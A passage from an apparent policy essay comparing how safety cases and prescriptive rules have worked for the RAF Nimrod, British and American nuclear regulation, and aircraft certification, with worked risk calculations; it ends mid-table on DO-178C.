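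Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), traces the accident back more than thirty years in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil industry. In about 1969, the aircraft's manufacturers fitted a duct that carried very hot air through the lower fuselage. They extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Together, these changes allowed fuel to reach metal at about 400°C. The Review concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct. It said that the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

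By then the Nimrod had a safety case in preparation, and military regulations had required one since September 2002. Three organisations worked on it between 2001 and 2005. The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticises all three.

| Organisation | Its job | What it did, according to the Review |
|---|---|---|
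| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Identify and assess the hazards | Rushed the work, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many it had left |
| Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence office in charge of the aircraft | Manage the work, then settle the remaining hazards | Gave the task to a fairly junior person, did not read the reports carefully, and signed off BAE's work |
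| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Act as independent adviser | Signed off BAE's work without having read any of its reports |

An "Open" hazard was one that BAE had not finished analysing, often with only a vague note that somebody should do further work. The two percentages overlap because a hazard could be both "Open" and "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was both. The project team classed it as "Tolerable" when settling the outstanding hazards, and such a fire later destroyed XV230.

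The engineers had listed a fire hazard involving the duct, H73, although the Review said that the safety case missed the key dangers. They failed to assess the hazard, and everyone responsible for checking the assessment then approved work they had not read properly. The Review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This conclusion is more convincing than most judgements made with hindsight, because nobody needed special imagination to think of the hazard.

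The Review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption made the safety case a formality. Staff searched the archives for design papers that would demonstrate the aircraft's safety. The Review called this "archaeological" because nobody was looking for gaps, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many other military safety cases, including routine outsourcing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft concerned.

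The people involved also worked under considerable pressure to save money. After a defence review in 1998, the Ministry's logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years, and it reorganised repeatedly. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that officers who wanted promotion had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed to be on top of their budgets.

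Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but changing how they were written. He wanted the Ministry to write them itself, keep them short and easy to understand, and put most effort into the most serious risks. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would not start by assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The Authority was set up because the Review had called for an independent regulator of military airworthiness, and it began work in April 2010. Its manual on safety cases, *MASSC*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

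Wilkinson says that the Nimrod had a seriously flawed version of the safety case, and that critics rely on it too heavily. This defence of the offshore regime is partly fair, because the Ministry of Defence owned and operated the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and supervised itself, whereas an oil company has to satisfy HSE. But the Nimrod had the same kind of document as an oil platform, and even an independent adviser, so a law that required only those things would not have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

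### Leveson's objections

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, distinguished safety cases from other ways of certifying a system and described their limitations. She began studying the subject after Deepwater Horizon, when many people were suggesting that safety cases would solve America's offshore problems. Her main objection concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is, and may stop looking for ways it could fail. In her 2014 summary, Leveson added that reviewers have the same bias, so a second reader does not necessarily help. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

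Leveson also doubts that regulators can judge the arguments they receive. Each company may choose its own form of argument and method of analysis, and no official can be expert in all of them. She describes a European regulator who told her that he relied on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates accident frequency from component failure rates, because the systems he certified had become too complex for regulators to understand. She asked how he could tell whether the calculations were reasonable if he did not understand the design, and he had no answer. This is a serious problem for any regulator of new technology, including AI, and a detailed rule avoids it only if somebody already knows what the rule should require.

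She also objects that nobody has shown that safety cases work better than the alternatives. Some of the safest industries do not use them. Civil aviation relies on prescriptive regulation, she says, and so does SUBSAFE, the programme that the US Navy created after it lost the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. The Navy had been losing a submarine every two or three years, but it has never lost one certified under SUBSAFE. The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, was not certified.

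Wilkinson's reply to the submarine example is persuasive. The Navy is one organisation with a few similar designs, so it can write detailed rules that fit all of them. Offshore companies run everything from floating drilling rigs to fixed steel platforms, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for prescriptive rules, that firms are similar and technology changes slowly, also support his argument. Wilkinson complains too that Leveson gives no source for her statement that offshore oil had "much higher accident rates" under safety cases. But he concedes that there are few rigorous studies, and that it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented an accident.

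Researchers who developed the method concede this too. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York, a centre of safety case research since the 1990s, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They describe published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) had earlier reviewed several British industries and found that safety cases were accepted practice, but they also noted the lack of evidence.

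Habli and colleagues think a safety case should be compared with whatever else the same money would have bought. Safety cases are expensive, and one can make a system less safe if it takes engineers away from better work. Trials are nearly impossible because no company will certify the same system twice by different methods just for an experiment. Few safety cases are public, and companies seldom share data, so even case studies are difficult. Steinzor disliked the safety case regime and its confidentiality, which also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the regime works.

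Narrower questions may be easier to test. In the same mailing-list discussion as Leveson, Andrew Rae, then an engineer at York, proposed testing which errors reviewers catch and whether an explicit argument helps or hinders them. A researcher could also tell some reviewers beforehand that a system is probably safe and see whether they find fewer faults. Rae expected a properly done safety case to be at least as good as prescriptive regulation, because following a rule doesn't show that the rule suits the system. But he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly railways, consistently did safety cases properly.

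### Making somebody argue the other side

The obvious remedy for confirmation bias is to have somebody look for evidence that the system is unsafe. In *NYTimes*, Squair (2014), an engineer replying to Leveson, said he would trust safety cases more if they had to survive "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and even more if their authors had to argue that the system was unsafe. He treats the claim of safety as a scientific hypothesis until somebody has challenged it with independent methods and evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) addresses Haddon-Cave's and Leveson's objections and says that a good safety case must also examine why a system may be unsafe.

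Wilkinson regards this as the regulator's job, and says the British and Australian offshore regimes emphasise rigorous challenge for this reason. The shorter documents Haddon-Cave proposed would also help. A reviewer is more likely to notice an unanalysed fire hazard in 50 pages than in several thousand, although a short document can also leave out inconvenient details.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists, went further in 2020 with a method called Assurance 2.0, which makes doubts part of the argument. Anyone who sees why a step might be wrong records the reason as a "defeater". The people writing the safety case must then either answer it or keep it on record and assess the remaining risk. They should stop only when they have considered the possible failures so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Even this demanding standard does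 not guarantee that they have thought of everything.

The method also asks how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a safe system from an unsafe one. For evidence E and a claim C, one way to measure this is the ratio

P(E | C) / P(E | not C),

the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Take the belief that 30 years of flying had shown the Nimrod to be safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound fleet has a 0.1% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a fuel fire, and a dangerous fleet a 2% chance. The sound fleet would get through 30 years without a loss with probability 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. For the dangerous fleet the figure is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The ratio is only about 1.8. An engineer who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should end up about 64% confident that the fleet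 was sound, which is nowhere near enough to excuse leaving a fire hazard unexamined.

However, writing doubts down does not ensure that anyone acts on them. BAE had in effect recorded a doubt about the Nimrod when it left H73 open, and the project team dismissed it by calling the risk tolerable. HSE can refuse to accept an offshore safety case with such a gap, but nobody outside the Ministry of Defence had the power to ground the Nimrod.

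## Nuclear power: risk targets, quality assurance and resident inspectors

In both Britain and the United States, a company needs a licence from a separate regulator to run a nuclear reactor, and the regulator can order the reactor to shut down. Nobody outside the Ministry of Defence had that power over the Nimrod. The main danger is that nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so if cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material over a wide area. The British regulator mainly asks the company to argue that its reactor is safe, while the American one sets many of the design requirements itself and checks the work in great detail.

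### Britain: a site licence and two levels of risk

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor without a site licence from the regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The standard licence has 36 conditions. Many are a form of management-based regulation, requiring the company to make and follow adequate arrangements for activities such as training or maintenance. Condition 23 requires a safety case, which must identify the limits the plant has to stay within. ONR can require the company to get its consent before restarting a reactor after a planned maintenance shutdown.

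Condition 15 requires periodic reviews of the safety case, in practice about every ten years. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of the guidance its inspectors use, says the company should re-examine the original design assumptions in these reviews, for example by checking whether parts have aged faster than the designers expected and whether climate change has made floods more severe.

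Inspectors compare the predicted frequency of accidents with two levels. They expect every plant to meet the upper one, the "basic safety level". Between the two levels, they ask whether the company has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If the frequency is below the lower level and the estimate is credible, they stop asking for improvements. ONR used to call the lower level the "basic safety objective". The draft renames it the "regulatory focus level", because it guides how inspectors should spend their time and is not a goal for companies.

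The levels depend on the radiation dose, measured in millisieverts (mSv), that the accident would give someone outside the site. A person in Britain receives roughly 2.7 mSv in an ordinary year, and a dose of 1,000 mSv raises the lifetime risk of fatal cancer by about five percentage points.

| Dose to a person off the site (mSv) | Upper level: accidents per year | Lower level: accidents per year |
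|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1–10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10–100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100–1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These figures apply to the combined risk from all accidents at a facility, so a company can't meet them by dividing one danger into many small ones. ONR sets stricter levels for accidents that would eventually kill 100 people or more. For those, the upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole site and the lower level is 1 in 10 million.

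The upper level has no legal force of its own, and some old plants exceed it. Such a plant may keep running if the company shows that it can do nothing more in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable. Otherwise ONR should consider shutting it down. This flexibility seems sensible for a plant that is expensive to rebuild, but it means the upper level limits risk only if ONR is willing to act on it.

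### The United States: design rules, Appendix B and inspectors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets much more detailed design requirements than the British regulator. A plant's emergency cooling system must still work if any one of its components fails. One performance standard is that the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel must not exceed 2,200°F after a pipe break. An American applicant also submits a long safety analysis, but its main purpose is to show that the design complies with the rules, whereas a British company must also show that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Once an American plant has its licence, the NRC generally has to justify the cost of a new safety requirement unless the plant needs it for adequate protection of the public.

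A good design is little use if the builder installs the wrong steel. Quality assurance means documented controls on design, manufacture and testing, meant to show that the plant a company built is the plant the regulator approved. The NRC's requirements are in Appendix B to its main reactor regulations, which has 18 criteria. For a safety valve, they work roughly like this:

- An engineer who did not design the valve checks the design.
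- The purchase order states the technical requirements, and the buyer checks that the supplier can meet them.
- Qualified welders make the welds, and technicians test the valve with calibrated instruments.
- Staff mark and set aside a valve that fails, so that nobody installs it by mistake. If the fault is serious, the company must find the cause and prevent a repeat.
- The company keeps the records, and auditors check whether people follow the whole system.

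The people responsible for quality must also be independent enough of cost and schedule pressures to raise problems. The NRC has enforced these requirements at great expense to companies. In 1982 it stopped safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio over quality assurance failures, and the owners later converted the nearly complete plant to burn coal. However, Appendix B mostly protects against a plant differing from its design. It offers less protection against flaws in the design itself, such as placing a well-documented pump in a basement that floods.

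The NRC also stations its own inspectors at each plant. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the NRC's senior manager to its commissioners, gives the current minimum as two per operating plant. These resident inspectors watch daily work and can respond quickly when something goes wrong. Specialists from regional offices visit for larger inspections.

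Since 2000 the NRC has graded its inspection findings green, white, yellow or red, replacing an older system that people considered inconsistent and highly subjective. For many findings, the colour depends on how much the problem increased the chance of core damage (serious overheating of the fuel). An increase of less than 1 in a million a year is green, and one of more than 1 in 10,000 a year is red. Worse colours bring more inspections and can eventually lead to a shutdown.

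The NRC's benchmark for a whole plant, based on the same kind of calculation, is that a reactor should suffer core damage less than about once in 10,000 years of operation. Unlike the British levels, this benchmark does not measure harm to people, because the containment building may still hold in the radioactive material after the core is damaged. It guides the NRC's decisions but is not a legal limit.

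### How a shared cause defeats three barriers

These frequencies come from probabilistic risk assessment. The analyst starts with an event that could lead to an accident, lists the barriers that should stop it, and works out how often all of them would fail.

Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid once every ten years and has three backup cooling systems. Each fails once in 100 demands, and any one of them is enough to protect the core. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

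0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million. With one demand every ten years, the core-damage frequency is 1 in 10 million a year.

Now suppose that 1 in 20 of each system's failures comes from something that disables all three at once, such as a flood or a maintenance error repeated on every pump. The other failures remain independent. The chance of losing all three becomes

(0.05 × 0.01) + (0.95 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.0005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.0005,

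or about 1 in 2,000. This is 500 times the first answer, although each system is exactly as reliable as before. The shared cause accounts for 99.8% of the total, and the core-damage frequency rises to about 1 in 20,000 a year.

Both results meet the American benchmark, but British inspectors would treat them very differently if the accident would give a neighbour more than 1,000 mSv. The first result falls below the lower level, so inspectors would not seek improvements. The second falls between the two levels, where ALARP applies.

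A fourth backup of the same kind would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too. It would be much better to replace one of the three with a system that the shared cause cannot affect. The chance of losing all three would then be about

(0.0005 + 0.0095²) × 0.01 ≈ 0.000006,

or 1 in 170,000, with no improvement in the reliability of any single system. This is why ONR wants independent barriers and not just several of them.

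The figure of 1 in 20 is the weak point. Analysts can use thousands of tests to estimate how often a pump fails, but they have seen few events that disabled every pump at a plant. They may also omit a shared cause because nobody thought of it.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps started, but somebody had left valves closed on both of their supply lines, so the second line gave no protection and no water got through for eight minutes.

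A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system then opened and failed to close. The control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also misread a rising water level in one tank as a sign that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and researchers have found no clear effect on public health.

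The accident exposed a weakness in the design rules, which had focused on the sudden break of a very large pipe. *Reactor Safety Study*, a probabilistic assessment for the NRC, had found in 1975 that small leaks and human error contributed greatly to the risk. This finding supports the use of probabilistic assessment, even though the study's total risk figures were highly uncertain. The NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

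In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. After the accident the NRC sped up its new programme of resident inspectors, and plant owners set up an institute to share operating experience.

### Davis-Besse in 2002

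Davis-Besse is also the best test of whether resident inspectors and quality assurance catch slow deterioration. In March 2002, workers found a hole in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only the lid's thin stainless-steel lining held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

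There had been signs for years. Workers had seen rust-coloured acid deposits on the lid, and rust clogged air filters so quickly that staff had to keep changing them. Appendix B required the company to find the cause of such a serious problem, but the company treated only the symptoms. The resident inspectors knew about some of the signs but did not recognise what they meant. The NRC had not rated Davis-Besse as a problem plant.

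The NRC could also have found the hole sooner. In late 2001 its staff knew that nozzles at similar reactors had cracked, and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait for a planned refuelling shutdown, and the two sides compromised on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced the decision. ONR's draft warns inspectors about this kind of reasoning, saying that a company should not justify a higher risk solely by its short duration or solely with numerical estimates.

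No radioactive material escaped, but the NRC later estimated that the plant had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before the discovery, around 60 times the benchmark. The NRC's demand for nozzle inspections led to the discovery, so the regime did not fail completely. But on-site inspectors don't help much if they lack the expertise or support to pursue what they see.

### Fukushima

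On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. Its operating reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the site and disabled almost all of the generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors lost cooling and their cores melted.

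The flood was the shared cause in the calculation above. Many of the generators and switchboards were low in the buildings, so one flood could disable them together. A single air-cooled generator at the sixth reactor survived, and workers used it to save the fifth and sixth reactors.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had raised its design estimate for a tsunami to about 6 metres. In 2008 its own staff calculated that a wave could reach more than 15 metres, but the company asked for further study and did not build new defences. Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The American offshore regulator had a similar conflict of interest before Deepwater Horizon, because it also collected oil revenue.

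A British periodic review should catch an outdated flood estimate, but Japan had periodic reviews too, so requiring them is not enough. Somebody also has to act on an alarming new calculation before everyone agrees that it is correct. After the accident, the British government reviewed its system. Its *UK sixth National Report to the Convention on Nuclear Safety* concluded that Britain needed no significant corrective action to meet its international obligations, although plant operators had found ways to improve resilience. This is only modestly reassuring, because the government was largely judging its own arrangements. The NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators, which is close to adding a different kind of barrier.

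### Predicted and observed core damage

Commercial reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. A benchmark of 1 core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years implies about two accidents over that period. The usual count is five reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima. That is about 1 per 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the benchmark.

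It is less clear whether this difference is meaningful. If the five reactors had melted independently, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce five or more meltdowns only about 5% of the time. But a single tsunami caused the three at Fukushima. Counting accident sites instead gives three events, and the same rate would produce three or more about 32% of the time. The count also depends on the definition of core damage, since fuel partially melted in some early reactors. Neither Britain nor the United States would have licensed Chernobyl's design, so the accident there is weak evidence about their regimes.

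The American record is even less informative. One core-damage accident in about 5,000 reactor-years is twice the benchmark rate of 1 in 10,000, but even if the true rate equalled the benchmark, the chance of at least one accident in that period would be about 39%. The data are therefore compatible with the benchmark and with considerably worse performance. They do not support claims that core damage happens only once in a million years, as some calculations for individual designs suggest. Such a figure may be right for a new design, but it rests on analysis rather than experience.

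Near misses provide more data. The NRC counts "accident sequence precursors", which are events or equipment faults that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage. King reports that the annual number has fallen by about 60% since 2000, and that unplanned emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s. These declines are better evidence of improvement than the absence of a meltdown, but they do not show which part of the regime caused the improvement, because companies also modified their equipment and learned from one another.

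### Britain's review of cost and delay

In 2025 both governments concluded that nuclear regulation had become too slow and expensive. Britain set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by John Fingleton, a former head of its competition regulator. The taskforce's interim report recorded complaints that uncertainty about what is "reasonably practicable" had produced a culture of risk aversion. In November, its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. It also recommended that ONR act as lead regulator, so that companies would not have to satisfy several agencies separately.

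The first proposal has some merit, because how much risk the public should accept in return for electricity is a political question and ministers answer to voters. But ONR would still have to decide whether a company's estimate is accurate, and the example of the three barriers suggests that this is harder than setting the standard.

The Taskforce also wanted safety cases to be written for the companies' own use again and not as "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about the Nimrod's safety case, and ONR's draft likewise calls the company the prime user of a safety case. But if the change meant that ONR no longer had to judge the safety argument before a reactor ran, Britain would lose a check that the Nimrod did not have.

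The Prime Minister accepted all the recommendations in December 2025, according to Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025). World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* (2026) reports that there were 47 and that the government plans to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time. ONR's revised principles were still a consultation draft in 2026.

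### The American executive order

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to overhaul its rules within 18 months. The administration also wants decisions on new reactors within 18 months. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* notes that only two reactors began operating under the old process in nearly 40 years, which gives supporters of reform a reasonable complaint. But those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, spent about four years in licensing and more than eleven years between licence and operation. Faster licensing would not have prevented most of that delay, though quality assurance and inspection may have added to the construction time.

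In March 2026 the NRC said that it was on course for the deadline of 23 November, as described in Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue "well into next year", as Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reported. The main changes had reached different stages by late 2026:

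| Change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| New licensing framework for commercial reactors | Final rule published on 30 March |
| 38% fewer hours of routine inspection | Commission approved it on 25 March |
| Overhaul of reactor rules, including earthquake design, control-room staffing and reporting | Proposed in September |
| Use of evidence from the Energy and Defense Departments' demonstration reactors | Final rule issued in October |
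| Faster hearings when somebody contests a licence | Final rule published on 3 November, for cases announced from 3 December |
| Narrower role for the NRC's independent safety advisers | Published on 17 November, to take effect in February 2027 unless serious objections arrive |

Some of these changes look fairly harmless. A company that has already tested a reactor for the Department of Energy should not have to repeat good tests. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports the objection that some of the data may be classified and that the departments may tolerate different risks. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently, and it stated in an added clause that its safety standards had not changed. The rule on hearings is also milder than the original proposal, because the NRC dropped a plan to restrict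 representation by non-lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

The change to the safety advisers is more worrying. Congress put the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, into law in 1957. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) explains that the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It will lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its power to recommend a new rule and receive a reply within 90 days. The estimated saving is less than $400,000 a year. Outside experts with no responsibility for a licence are well placed to point out a shared cause of failure that everyone else has missed.

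The case for fewer inspections rests on the improvements King describes. He puts the existing programme at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors, so a 38% cut would leave about 1,250. The NRC is keeping both resident inspectors at each plant. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says the agency is cutting work that produced few findings or safety benefits. The NRC is dropping five of the resident inspectors' procedures and moving their most important parts into others, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

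Stopping inspections that find nothing is reasonable up to a point, but a procedure may find little because companies prepare for it. Inspectors will also record fewer problems of very low safety significance, though the early signs at Davis-Besse looked minor to the people who saw them. At least one NRC employee formally disagreed with the change to how inspectors screen findings, and the NRC has not published the objection.

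The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says that the executive orders compromised the NRC's independence, partly by requiring the agency to send rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh denies this and says that the NRC will not approve an unsafe reactor to meet a deadline. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. That loss may matter more than any single rule, because a faster review needs staff who can quickly tell which parts of a design are dangerous.

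Core-damage accidents are too rare to show soon whether these reforms have gone too far. Even if the reforms tripled a risk of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, the 94 or so American reactors would have such an accident only about once every 35 years. Precursors to these accidents should reveal a problem much sooner, but the NRC learns about them from inspections and companies' reports. It is reducing inspections, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists less routine reporting among the changes the NRC proposed in September.

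## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners fly so many hours that a regulator can learn far more from their accidents than from a handful of reactor meltdowns. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which some proposals for an AI regulator take as a model, still has to approve an airliner's design before any airline may carry passengers in it. For the worst failures, it looks for a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Nobody can measure a probability that small before the aircraft enters service, so manufacturers have to argue that their design achieves it. Boeing's argument for the 737 MAX relied partly on a mistaken assumption about pilots.

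### From a design to a single aircraft

The FAA's first approval, the type certificate, covers the design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which rules apply, and the manufacturer then uses analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets them. To get a production certificate, which covers the factory, the manufacturer needs a quality system to reliably produce aircraft that match the approved design. Appendix B has a similar requirement for nuclear plants.

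Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a safe condition. If the FAA later finds a dangerous fault that other aircraft of the same type may share, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the affected aircraft or to change how crews fly them.

A manufacturer that modifies an old design can apply for an amended type certificate. The FAA then applies its newest rules mainly to the parts that changed, and it allows exceptions where compliance would be impractical. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to prove again that a well-tried wing is safe, but outdated features can also remain in the design for decades.

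### One in a billion flight hours

The main rule for an airliner's systems, such as its electronics and flight controls, is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. It requires a failure to be rarer the worse its effect would be. The rule describes how rare in terms such as "extremely improbable", and the FAA's compliance guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives approximate probabilities for these terms.

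| Severity | Effect of the failure | Highest permitted frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
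| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA added the separate "hazardous" category to the rule only in August 2024, through *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardised the criteria for different systems. The figure for catastrophic failures is much older. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faulty systems caused 10% of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the permitted risk equally among them:

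0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001.

Both the 10% and the 100 were rough guesses. An aircraft with 500 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the total risk that the British officials intended. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service. It does not treat the limit as a target for the accident rate.

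Meeting the number is not enough, because the rule also says that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, with a few narrow exceptions. Designers therefore try to ensure that at least two things must go wrong. Suppose a backup has a hidden fault no more than one-thousandth of the time, and the main system fails once in a million hours. The chance of losing both is then

0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000000001

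per flight hour, which meets the limit. As with the reactor's three cooling systems, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Manufacturers therefore have to look for shared causes, such as a fire, a burst tyre or the same maintenance mistake on both systems.

### The rule of three

It would be simpler to test the whole aircraft until everyone was satisfied, but a short calculation shows why this can't work. Let p be the chance of a failure in any one hour, and suppose the system runs for n hours without failing. If each hour is independent, the probability of this clean record is

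(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give a clean record only 5% of the time. A higher value of p would make the clean record even less likely. So

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an engineer who sees no failures in 3,000 hours can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 per hour. The limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per hour, a million times lower. Showing that a system meets it takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. These figures assume that the test conditions match those in service and that nobody changes the design during the test.

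Engineers can avoid much of this problem more easily with hardware than with software. They can run hundreds of valves until some fail, measure the failure rate, and combine it with the rates for other parts.

### Butler and Finelli's argument about software

Software failures come from programming errors rather than wear. An error is present from the first day and causes a failure when the right combination of inputs arrives. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could show such errors were rare enough for flight control.

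If a program may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time between failures is about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing ten copies at once should expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Another approach is to fix each error as it appears and extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers had removed one error, and on fewer than 0.1% after they had removed six. A flight control program that receives ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about 3 in a million billion. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the experimental data and calculated that the programmers would need to remove 23 errors to reach that rate. Finding the last error alone would take about 340,000 years.

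Engineers had more hope for redundancy, which had worked with hardware. Three teams would write the program separately, and the majority would decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together only about 3 times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Leveson, the critic of safety cases, and John Knight had tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

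A test long enough to rule out such shared errors is as impractical as testing the whole system. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the danger by a factor of several hundred.

Butler and Finelli accept that testers can demonstrate very low failure rates for a program that receives one input a day, if they can run the inputs through it much faster than that. This doesn't help with flight control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second. They also predicted that major disasters would almost certainly become more frequent as computers took over life-critical tasks, but airline travel has become much safer since 1993. Software can evidently be good enough, but the improved record does not provide a way to measure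 a new program's reliability before it flies. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise found that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

### DO-178C: more rigour for worse failures

Butler and Finelli saw two options, accepting a weaker reliability requirement or no longer trying to demonstrate the figure by experiment, and found neither appealing. Civil aviation had already chosen the second. Its software standard, now called DO-178C, specifies how carefully a company must develop and check a program, and it requires more care where an error would do more harm. RTCA, an American standards body, published the current version in 2011, and the FAA accepts it as a way of complying with the rules.

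| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives the developer must meet | What the tests must do |
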